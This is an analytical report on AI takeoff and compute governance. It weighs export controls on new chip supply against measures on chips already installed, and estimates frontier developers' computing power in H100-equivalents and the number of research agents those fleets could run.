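# Installed AI chips versus new chip supply as the lever that matters in a fast AI takeoff

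## The argument and the terms it uses

AI chips are processors that do very large numbers of simple multiplications at once. Every leading AI system is developed in data centres full of them. Because the chips are physical, expensive and fairly easy to count, researchers and governments have based many of their plans for controlling AI on them. The best-known policy in force, the export controls that the United States began in October 2022, restricts chips that buyers have not yet received. Some researchers doubt that such a policy would help in the scenario that worries them most, in which AI systems do AI research themselves. Better software might then drive very fast progress on chips that are already running, and a ban on new deliveries would change little until the critical period was over.

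### Chips in use and chips on the way

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. It uses its chips for training, experiments and inference. Training uses a huge body of text and other data to adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its output improves. For a leading model, this occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Before that, researchers test ideas for better training methods on smaller runs. Experiment compute is the computing power used for these tests. Inference is the running of a finished model, either for customers or as an agent that does research for the developer, and inference compute is the computing power used for it.

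Largely the same chips can do all of this work, so a developer that wants to run more experiments next week can free up chips by serving fewer customers instead of buying new ones.

Fleets mix chips of different makes and ages, so a plain count says little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates of the computing power that the largest developers use, states each fleet in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed:

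H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of one chip ÷ peak speed of one H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The comparison uses 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that suits AI models, or 16-bit arithmetic for chips that lack an 8-bit mode. H100e leaves out memory and networking, so two fleets with the same H100e figure can differ a good deal in how well they run a large model.

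It is also hard to say which chips belong to which AI developer, because developers often don't own the chips they use. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, while Google DeepMind can't use much of Google's computing power because Google rents it out or uses it for other work. The installed base therefore means all AI chips now operating in data centres, whoever owns or rents them. New supply means AI chips that have yet to be made, delivered or switched on. A developer can gain computing power without new supply by renting a larger share of the installed base.

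The installed base is a stock, the number of chips that exist at one moment. New supply is a flow, the number that arrive over a period. Next month's stock is this month's stock plus the chips that arrive, minus those that fail or that their owners retire. A policy that restricts the flow slows the stock's growth but doesn't reduce the existing stock, so its effect builds up month by month. For AI chips, the flow is large relative to the stock. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, relying on Epoch AI's figures, puts the doubling time of the world's total at seven months since 2022. At that rate, one month's arrivals add about a tenth to the stock, and seven months' arrivals double it. Much of the disagreement is about whether the one-month or the seven-month comparison better fits the length of a takeoff.

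Two kinds of policy act on the flow of new chips. Export controls change where new chips may go by banning the sale of listed goods to listed destinations or requiring a license for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the American controls on China as covering both AI chips above set performance thresholds and the equipment for making advanced chips. Limits on chip production would cap how many AI chips factories make, which would slow the growth of the installed base everywhere, including in the countries that imposed the limits.

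Export controls differ from limits on total chip supply, though discussions of takeoff often conflate the two. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) explains that the American export controls exist to constrain the military and commercial systems of potential adversaries. If a takeoff begins at an American company, the controls can hold back its rivals abroad. However early they start, they do not slow the company itself, because they take no chips away from developers in the United States and may leave it more chips to buy.

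### Takeoff, with and without more chips

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that a sufficiently intelligent machine could "design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The broader term now is takeoff, a period in which AI progress becomes much faster because AI does the research. Estimates of how long it would last differ enormously. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified possible transitions from human-level AI to something radically smarter by how long they would take. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

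The dispute about chips mostly concerns takeoffs that last from a few months to a couple of years. These are moderate on Bostrom's scale, though very fast by ordinary standards. The dispute hardly arises outside that range. In a three-day takeoff, no government would act on chips, installed or new, unless it had prepared the measure beforehand. In a thirty-year takeoff, nearly all the chips that mattered would be ones that haven't been made yet.

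A takeoff could draw on more chips, better software, or both. Software here means nearly everything except the hardware, including the model's design, the training method, the data, and the tools around the finished system. Better software lets developers do more with the same chips. For instance, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a constant standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, according to an OpenAI analysis cited in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). A software-driven takeoff is one in which such gains are enough without more chips.

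Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion and define it with hardware held constant to isolate the effect of software. In reality, they expect the number of chips to keep growing, which would make an explosion more likely.

Progress can "accelerate" in two ways when AI systems take over research. It might jump to a higher speed and stay there, or it might keep gaining speed because each improvement produces better automated researchers, which find the next improvement sooner. Only the second is an explosion in the strict sense, and it has to overcome the tendency of good ideas to get harder to find. But the jump alone might be enough to make a slow policy take effect too late. If research ran ten times as fast as now, without speeding up further, four years of progress would still fit into about five months.

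### The argument in premises

With these terms, the case for turning from new chips to installed ones looks like this:

1. Software progress can accelerate on a fixed number of chips. The section "Whether more AI researchers speed up research when chips are fixed" tests this.
2. Frontier developers already have enough chips for this to happen. "How much computing power frontier developers already have" and "How many AI researchers the installed chips could run" deal with it.
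3. The acceleration would be largely over before a change in new supply altered the stock of chips much. The test of this comes in "How long a halt in new chips takes to matter".
4. So controls on new supply act too late, and measures on installed chips are what count. "What export controls have done, and how quickly" and "Measures that act on chips already installed" take up the two halves of this conclusion.

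Anyone who accepts every step of the argument holds the installed-base view that, in a takeoff, only measures that act on chips already running can work in time.

"Enough" in premise 2 could mean enough chips to run automated researchers, or enough to run their experiments as well. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all of AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. That comparison covers only the number of researchers, but their experiments will also need chips from the same fleet. A company could therefore have enough chips to run a million researchers but far too few to run their experiments too.

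Premise 3 compares the length of a takeoff with the time a supply cut takes to have an effect, but it doesn't specify when the cut begins. A government that stops deliveries once a takeoff is visible will see little effect for the first month or two, whereas restrictions imposed five years earlier will already have helped determine the size and location of the installed base. The conclusion that supply controls act "too late" therefore applies only to controls that start late.

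Even if supply controls come too late, controls on installed chips may not come in time either. They have to be prepared in advance, and they have to limit something that still matters when they take effect. Eth and Davidson regard hardware-based policy as a valuable start, but warn that in a software explosion measures of computing power would quickly go out of date for the leading developers. They would add continuous monitoring of companies' research and tests of the systems that companies use internally. If a government capped the number of chips a developer could use for research, each month of software progress would let those chips do more. That progress would weaken the cap for the same reason that export controls look weak in a software-driven takeoff, so there is a real possibility that neither kind of control works.

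### Hardware overhang

The idea that enough computing hardware might already exist when the AI software arrives is much older than today's AI industry. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines an argument made by several well-known AI researchers. They argued that computing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, that the software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. Critics usually disputed the step from cheap hardware to software. The paper works out what to expect in either case, whether the critics were right or wrong.

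Sandberg (2010) summarised the talk in *Why early singularities are softer*. If hardware limits AI progress, researchers will build the first human-level AI about as soon as the largest computer they can afford is able to run it. That computer will have little room for extra copies, so the intelligence explosion can go no faster than new hardware arrives. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving for years past the necessary level while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, there will be far more computing power than one human-level AI needs, and people can immediately run many copies, or faster ones. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". He concluded that an early takeoff would be gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth.

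Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, repeated the point a few months later, and Bostrom's book brought it to a much wider public. Bostrom wrote the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A large pool of existing hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project can become more capable just by spreading to more machines. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives before cheap hardware, so the first powerful AI is expensive and therefore rare.

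At first sight, the industry of 2026 looks more like the hardware-limited case, since frontier developers spend as much on chips as they can raise. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* had already made a similar objection to Bostrom, arguing that if extra hardware was cheap and useful, the project would have bought it on the way to human level, so the overhang would probably be gone by the time it was supposed to matter. This seems right about idle machines, but the modern installed-base view depends on a different surplus, the chips that are now busy with customers or training and that a developer could reassign to automated researchers once it has some. Training a model takes an enormous number of chips working together, while running one copy takes few, so the fleet that trained the model can run a great many copies of it.

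Part of the 2010 reasoning is in tension with premise 1. Sandberg argued that software might come last because research has serial bottlenecks, steps that have to happen one after another. He thought ten thousand people working for a year probably cannot beat a thousand people working on the same thing for ten years, and nobody can move on from an experiment until the results are in. But automated researchers would run into those bottlenecks too, so a surplus of chips that could run a hundred thousand of them would produce much less progress than their number would lead you to expect. Running them faster would shorten the thinking but not the wait for results. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes the strong version of this claim, that discovery through experiment takes time that no amount of intelligence can remove. If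 serial bottlenecks make software hard, an overhang is more likely but would add less to progress.

The early writers also did not conclude that policy should ignore new hardware. Among the precautions against a late, sharp takeoff, Sandberg mentioned a "deliberate slowing of Moore's law", the long-running trend of cheaper computing power, though he doubted that anyone would want it. According to the summary of a later Bostrom chapter in *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, more hardware progress before the takeoff means more overhang and a faster explosion. A production limit therefore shrinks the overhang if it starts years ahead, but not if it starts when the software is finished, because the overhang is already in place by then.

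### The supply view

People who hold the supply view think that control over new chips still decides how far and how fast a takeoff goes, and who leads it. New chips add to the installed base, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts export controls among the few tools that can stop a dangerous build-up in advance. State-of-the-art chips are also hard to stockpile, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Research needs chips for experiments as well as researchers. If the two are complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other, a shortage of chips would make self-improvement fizzle out. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether they are. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that those with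 more computing power will stay ahead even as algorithms improve. If a takeoff lasted a year and the world's stock of computing power kept doubling every seven months, about 70 percent of the computing power running at the end would have arrived after the takeoff began.

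## How much computing power frontier developers already have

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e, nearly all of it rented. Google owned about five million, according to the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), but Google DeepMind used only about a third of that amount. OpenAI and DeepMind were therefore about level in use, although Google was far ahead in ownership. Use is the better measure for premise 2, that frontier developers already have enough chips for a software-driven takeoff, because a developer can do research just as well on rented chips as on its own.

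Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power that each of five developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The 90 percent interval is the range that Epoch AI thinks has a nine in ten chance of containing the true figure.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for electrical power |
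| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip holdings and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its electrical power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip holdings and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about two data centres |

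Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's AI division, and SpaceXAI is the developer that was called xAI until SpaceX bought it. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more computing power, but Anthropic almost certainly had less than OpenAI.

### From gigawatts to H100e

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over several years, and it did so in electrical power. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert the 2025 figure into a number of chips, Epoch AI needs to know how much power was actually available, how much each chip draws, and which chips OpenAI had.

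OpenAI seems to round its power figure to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the true value could be up to 50 megawatts (MW) above or below 1,900 MW. Epoch AI also suspects that the figure is slightly low, and its median estimate is 1,950 MW.

An H100 draws about 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's power. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for the rest of the computing equipment, which brings the total to 1,453 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts with both additions included, but counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e). A megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, or about 1,210 if they are GB200s.

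OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that what OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia sold that year, after some allowance for the time it takes to install the chips. For the end of 2025 this gives about 1.48 chips of the older Hopper generation, to which the H100 belongs, for every Blackwell chip:

H100e per megawatt = (1.48 × 1 + 1 × 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 W + 1 × 2,090 W) ≈ 945

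At that rate, 1,950 MW would power about 1.84 million H100e. The full model's estimate is lower, at 1.74 million. It also includes older, less efficient A100 chips that OpenAI was probably still renting, and it draws each input from a range instead of using a fixed value.

Most of the error in this estimate comes from uncertainty about the mix of chips. The same power would have meant 1.34 million H100e if all of OpenAI's chips had been Hoppers, and 2.36 million if all had been GB200s. Neither extreme is realistic, but the estimate changes noticeably if the Blackwell chips went live a few months earlier or later.

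It is also unclear what the 1.9 GW figure covers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI counted only the power for computing equipment, but gives a 10 percent chance that the figure also included cooling and the rest of the building. If it did, the true computing power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. The allowance for other equipment could be anywhere from 0 to 35 percent, and rounding adds little uncertainty by comparison.

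OpenAI's cloud spending provides a check on the power-based estimate. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI combines that sum with the rental prices of the time to estimate 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods share few inputs, so their agreement is good evidence that the total is about right. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 H100e and the spending method 506,000.

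The estimate probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the estimate by up to a quarter, but leaving them out seems right when considering a takeoff, because OpenAI can't move those chips to research.

### Weaker evidence for the other four

Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic starts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. The memo is not strong evidence, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic and wants to impress its investors, and Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI then multiplies the power by 865 H100e per megawatt. This rate is lower than OpenAI's because about half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Blackwell chips.

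Evidence from one data centre campus supports a total of this size. Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere. However, Anthropic's spending suggests a lower total. It reportedly paid 42 percent as much as OpenAI for cloud computing in 2025, while the memo implied it had about three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap.

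For Google and Meta the calculation starts from the chips that the parent company owns:

- DeepMind: 4.98 million H100e owned × 0.69 already running × 0.46 for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 2.31 million H100e owned × 0.74 already running × 0.52 for the laboratory, plus about 0.09 million rented ≈ 1.0 million

The estimates of each laboratory's share of its company's computing power are the weak inputs. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity served Google Cloud in 2025. But some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for Cloud customers, and the other half also runs products such as advertising. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and doesn't publish the split. Epoch AI calls its range for Meta, from 33 to 80 percent,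 "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

SpaceXAI's total is the most certain, because nearly all of it was in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, whose chips the company has publicly described. The total is 635,000 H100e in Epoch AI's documentation and 615,000 in the launch post, a difference too small to matter.

### Growth during 2026

Epoch AI's count stops at December 2025. Every total for late 2026 is a projection, based only on spending figures, forecasts of electrical power and the terms of individual deals.

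Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The figure is consistent with the company's own accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that these expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, over the first nine months of the year, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Anthropic had spent $8.9 billion of that by the end of June, leaving about $9.9 billion for the third quarter. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion in 2026.

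Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to more than triple during 2026 because newer chips do more work per dollar. That would take it from 1.74 million H100e to more than 5.2 million by December. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also mentions outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of the year. At the 2025 rate of 945 H100e per megawatt, that is 4.7 to 5.7 million H100e each, and somewhat more if most of the added chips are newer. Five million each, about as much as all of Google owned a year earlier, is a reasonable working figure, but it could easily be off by a million or two either way.

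Anthropic's spending probably overstates how much its fleet has grown, because the company has been paying more for each chip. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that after demand exceeded its supply in the third quarter, the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above its long-term rates. If the full $5 billion is included in the quarter's expenses, it accounts for half of them.

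Google's terms with SpaceX show how much prices have risen. Google is to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e per hour, roughly three times what Epoch AI assumes Meta paid on long contracts at the end of 2025.

SpaceX now rents a large amount of computing power to other developers. Its two Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100e when Epoch AI wrote in September, and perhaps 1.1 million of that had been left for SpaceXAI in the middle of the year. Google's rental will reduce SpaceXAI's share further. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's total monthly compute bill in the third quarter.

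Beyond these deals, Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and the buildings and equipment around it. Only about $70 billion is due within a year. Most of the rest is for capacity that hasn't been delivered yet, which makes it new supply. People who hold the supply view can fairly point out that a company that already expects to have about five million H100e still plans to depend mostly on chips that don't exist yet. But Anthropic wants the new chips partly to serve more customers, so the spending doesn't show that it considers its present fleet too small for automated research.

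### How developers divide chips between customers and research

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024, and the other half to run models for customers. The research half came to roughly 900,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments and other exploratory work rather than for training the models it released. Epoch AI has found the same pattern at other laboratories. If 2025 was similar, OpenAI used more than a quarter of its total compute for the kind of work that a software-driven takeoff would need.

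Anthropic leans further towards research. The evidence is unusually good because it comes from the company's S-1, the document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware works out from it that Anthropic divided its compute spending in the first half of 2026 like this:

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | at most $2.38 billion | at most 27% |
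| Free access to Claude | at most $0.64 billion | at most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | at least 66% |

A year earlier, paying customers had accounted for up to 44 percent. Their share fell while revenue rose fourteenfold, which would be surprising if demand had overwhelmed the company. Serving had become much cheaper per dollar of revenue, and Anthropic had evidently kept most of its added capacity for its own work. However, these figures are shares of spending, and chips differ in price, so the division of H100e could be somewhat different. "Internal use" also includes Claude's work for Anthropic's staff, which the filing doesn't separate from training and experiments.

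DeepMind and Meta publish nothing comparable. Epoch AI guesses from Alphabet's spending on shared AI research that DeepMind used on the order of a million H100e for research at the end of 2025, but it treats this as weak evidence.

### Finding more research compute without new chips

The most that a developer can gain by moving its customers' chips to research follows from the research share:

largest possible increase in research compute = 1 ÷ present research share

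OpenAI uses half of its computing power for research, so moving all its customer-serving chips to research would at most double its research compute. Anthropic, which uses 66 percent for research, could increase its research compute by a factor of about 1.5. The companies would reach these limits only if they stopped serving customers entirely, and they could get the increase only once. A fleet that quadruples every year doubles in six months, so dropping every customer would give OpenAI's researchers about as much additional compute as half a year of recent growth. A developer that had already moved most of its chips to research would gain even less. Each of the two companies has several hundred thousand H100e or more serving customers, but this reserve is modest relative to the research compute they already have.

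The main advantage of reassigning installed chips is speed, since nobody has to build or install anything. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) describes Anthropic's own software for spreading work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. A company with this setup could probably reassign a good part of its chips quickly. Anthropic may have less control over the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own customers, which made up roughly a tenth of its computing power in 2025.

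Developers can also free chips without turning customers away, by making their models cheaper to run. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut costs per task by about 40 percent compared with the previous Opus while preserving the company's profit margins. When demand exceeds supply, new customers would normally use the freed chips, but a developer could keep them for itself instead.

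Renting could in theory add much more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these would have been running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five developers together probably used less than half. Its September median estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38 percent of 16 million and 51 percent of 12 million, so "less than half" is likely but not certain.

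The world's remaining AI chips were used to recommend videos, serve the customers of smaller AI companies, run models that anyone can download, and support work in fields such as biology and robotics. If the larger total is right, these chips amounted to about ten million H100e, and a tenth of that would have enlarged OpenAI's fleet by more than half.

Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 shows that a transfer on this scale can happen. xAI built the data centre for its own models and filled it with about 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, along with part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100e of already installed chips, equal to nearly a quarter of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

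This case gives premise 2 only limited support, though. The chips moved from one frontier developer to another, so the five developers' total stayed the same. SpaceX was also filling Colossus 2 with newer chips, which must have made Colossus 1 easier to give up. If new deliveries had stopped, SpaceX might well have kept Colossus 1.

Google and Meta could give their AI labs more of the chips they already have. If Google gave DeepMind all of its running chips instead of 46 percent of them, DeepMind's computing power would slightly more than double. But half of Google's capacity serves Google Cloud, whose customers include Anthropic. Any chips DeepMind took back from Anthropic would move computing power from one frontier developer to another without increasing their combined total.

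The leading developers' room to expand by renting computing power from others is also shrinking. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. The later a takeoff begins, the smaller the share left to rent, although the leading developers' own fleets will be far larger by then.

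### What it would cost to move the chips

A developer that moved chips away from serving customers would give up a lot of revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from customers and spent about $2.4 billion serving them, earning almost $7 for each dollar spent. Moving the first chips would lose less revenue per dollar of serving costs, because a sensible company would start with those serving free users and its least profitable customers. Moving all the chips that serve customers would end a business that, together with OpenAI's, was bringing in $105 billion a year by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

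A company that stopped serving its customers would still have to pay for its chips. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that, in an earlier draft of the filing, about 80 percent of Anthropic's planned spending either couldn't be canceled or would be owed regardless of use. Customers can leave at any time, as Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), and a company that cut them off for a year could not count on their return.

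Losing revenue probably wouldn't stop a developer that believed a takeoff had begun and expected it to be short. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and about $70 billion of its commitments fall due in the following twelve months. Without any customers, it could have paid those bills for a year and still had money for salaries, but it couldn't have kept this up for several years. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has agreed to spend. Lost revenue therefore limits how long a developer can divert chips from its customers more than whether it can do so. This supports the installed-base view, which is about short takeoffs.

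Existing contracts are a harder limit on renting. Cloud companies have already promised much of the world's capacity to customers, often for years. Epoch AI, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that five-year contracts are typical. A frontier developer can offer to buy out those customers, but a company whose products depend on the chips may refuse any realistic price.

Developers can also lose capacity they rent. From early 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreements on 90 days' notice. On the timetable in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the capacity under the first agreement could be gone by early April. SpaceX has an AI developer of its own, so a takeoff would give it a reason to want the chips back. A government's advance count of Anthropic's chips could therefore prove too high if SpaceX decided to end the agreements.

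Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's AI chips could produce, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The calculation is for Kimi K2.6, a large openly available model, running on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40 percent of world supply at the end of 2025. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of text to read, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens to read, as in a long programming session.

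Epoch AI's rough guesses for demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, so there was plenty of capacity for short requests and possibly too little for long ones. The growth rates are more worrying. Supply for a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year and demand perhaps 10-fold, so the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple every year.

Epoch AI stresses that the token estimates are uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows which models produce today's tokens, and smaller models keep taking over work that once needed large ones. The companies' behaviour is better evidence of a shortage. Anthropic reduced its users' quotas at peak hours, and its S-1 describes customer demand as exceeding its available compute. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that even with record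 capital spending, companies could not get enough computing power to meet full demand.

During a shortage few chips are idle, so nearly every chip used for automated research has to be taken from someone willing to pay for it. A developer that reassigns its own chips loses more revenue than it would without a shortage, but it can do so without anyone's permission. A developer that wants to rent more chips has to outbid other users. If several frontier developers decided at the same time that a takeoff had begun, they would also bid against one another, and much of their money would go into higher prices instead of more computing power.

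## How many AI researchers the installed chips could run

A developer could run between about 45,000 and seven million AI agents at once on 6 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The range is wide because the count depends heavily on the size of the model and how much text each agent has to keep in context. Even 45,000 agents would far outnumber a research staff of a few thousand, so a shortage of chips to run them probably wouldn't hold back a software-driven takeoff. It is much more doubtful whether the agents of 2026 can do a researcher's job.

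### The formula and a worked example

An agent, in this count, is one continuously running session of a model that works on a task with tools such as a code editor. The number that a fleet can run is:

agents running at once = chips × share assigned × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, expects a leading developer to use 6 percent of its computing power to run research agents in 2027. The share is that low in the forecast because additional agents would lack chips for their experiments. For a developer with 1.7 million H100e, 6 percent is 102,000 H100e, or about 40,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. OpenAI probably had around 400,000 Blackwells at the end of 2025, so it could have run all these agents on its newest hardware.

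Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6 could generate 6 billion tokens a second if each request has 25,000 input tokens. Counting each chip as a GB200, that is about 8.6 million H100e, or about 700 tokens a second per H100e. Shorter requests raise the speed and longer ones lower it.

For the speed of each agent, Epoch AI uses 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest that users find acceptable. The large commercial models of spring 2026 ran at 30 to 60. With 25,000-token requests the result is:

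102,000 × 700 ÷ 35 ≈ 2 million agents

But Kimi K2.6 is probably much smaller than the best commercial models. OpenAI charged 7.5 times Kimi's price per token for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi's developer sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to run, and the same chips can run about 27% as many agents.

| Text to read per request | Tokens per second per H100e | Agents at once, Kimi K2.6 | Agents at once, model 3.75 times as costly |
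|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2,300 | 6.8 million | 1.8 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 700 | 2.0 million | 540,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 58 | 170,000 | 45,000 |

The middle row probably fits coding agents best. NVIDIA describes a test built from recorded coding sessions, in which requests range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000. But Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, also says that coding agents run for hundreds of turns and routinely carry more than 100,000 tokens. Research agents on long projects would be closer to that higher figure.

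The bottom row is too pessimistic because Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange, so the chips process all 128,000 tokens again for each 1,000 they generate. A working agent can keep most of what it has read in the chips' memory, which avoids processing it again. A reasonable central estimate is therefore a few hundred thousand agents of frontier size, or about a hundred for each member of a research staff of 3,000.

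### Why peak speed misleads

H100e compares how fast chips do arithmetic, but memory speed often limits how fast an agent runs. A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it reads all the text at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and stores its intermediate results in a cache. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) and the agent's cache from memory.

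Epoch AI gives the example of a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6. The model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The weights must be read once for each token an agent writes, so an agent alone on the rack would need 0.87 seconds of reading for 1,000 tokens. Moving the data for 870 agents that write 1,000 tokens each takes only about 1.3 seconds, because the agents share each reading of the weights and add only their own caches. This sharing is the main reason that one fleet can run so many copies of a model.

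An agent's cache grows with the amount of text, from about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens to what would be about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000. The rack has room for nearly 2,900 of the larger caches, but it can't serve that many agents at 35 tokens a second because it has to read an agent's whole cache for each token. Epoch AI finds that real systems achieve about 30 percent of the rated memory speed. At that memory speed, a rack could serve about a thousand of these agents if their text is already in memory.

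That is about 14 agents per chip, or 550,000 on the developer's 102,000 H100e, more than three times the Kimi figure in the table's bottom row. The calculation leaves out the work of reading new material, which would lower the number. It also leaves out speculative decoding, which would raise the number by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check.

A large model doesn't fit into one chip's memory, so the chips in a rack have to exchange data at every step, and slow links leave them waiting. The 30 percent figure includes some of this waiting. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that memory capacity can also be a limit, leaving a system's arithmetic units and memory connections both underused because the memory is full and can't hold more agents. H100e doesn't account for memory capacity. The H200 has 76 percent more memory than the H100, according to Epoch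 AI, but the two count equally because they have the same peak speed.

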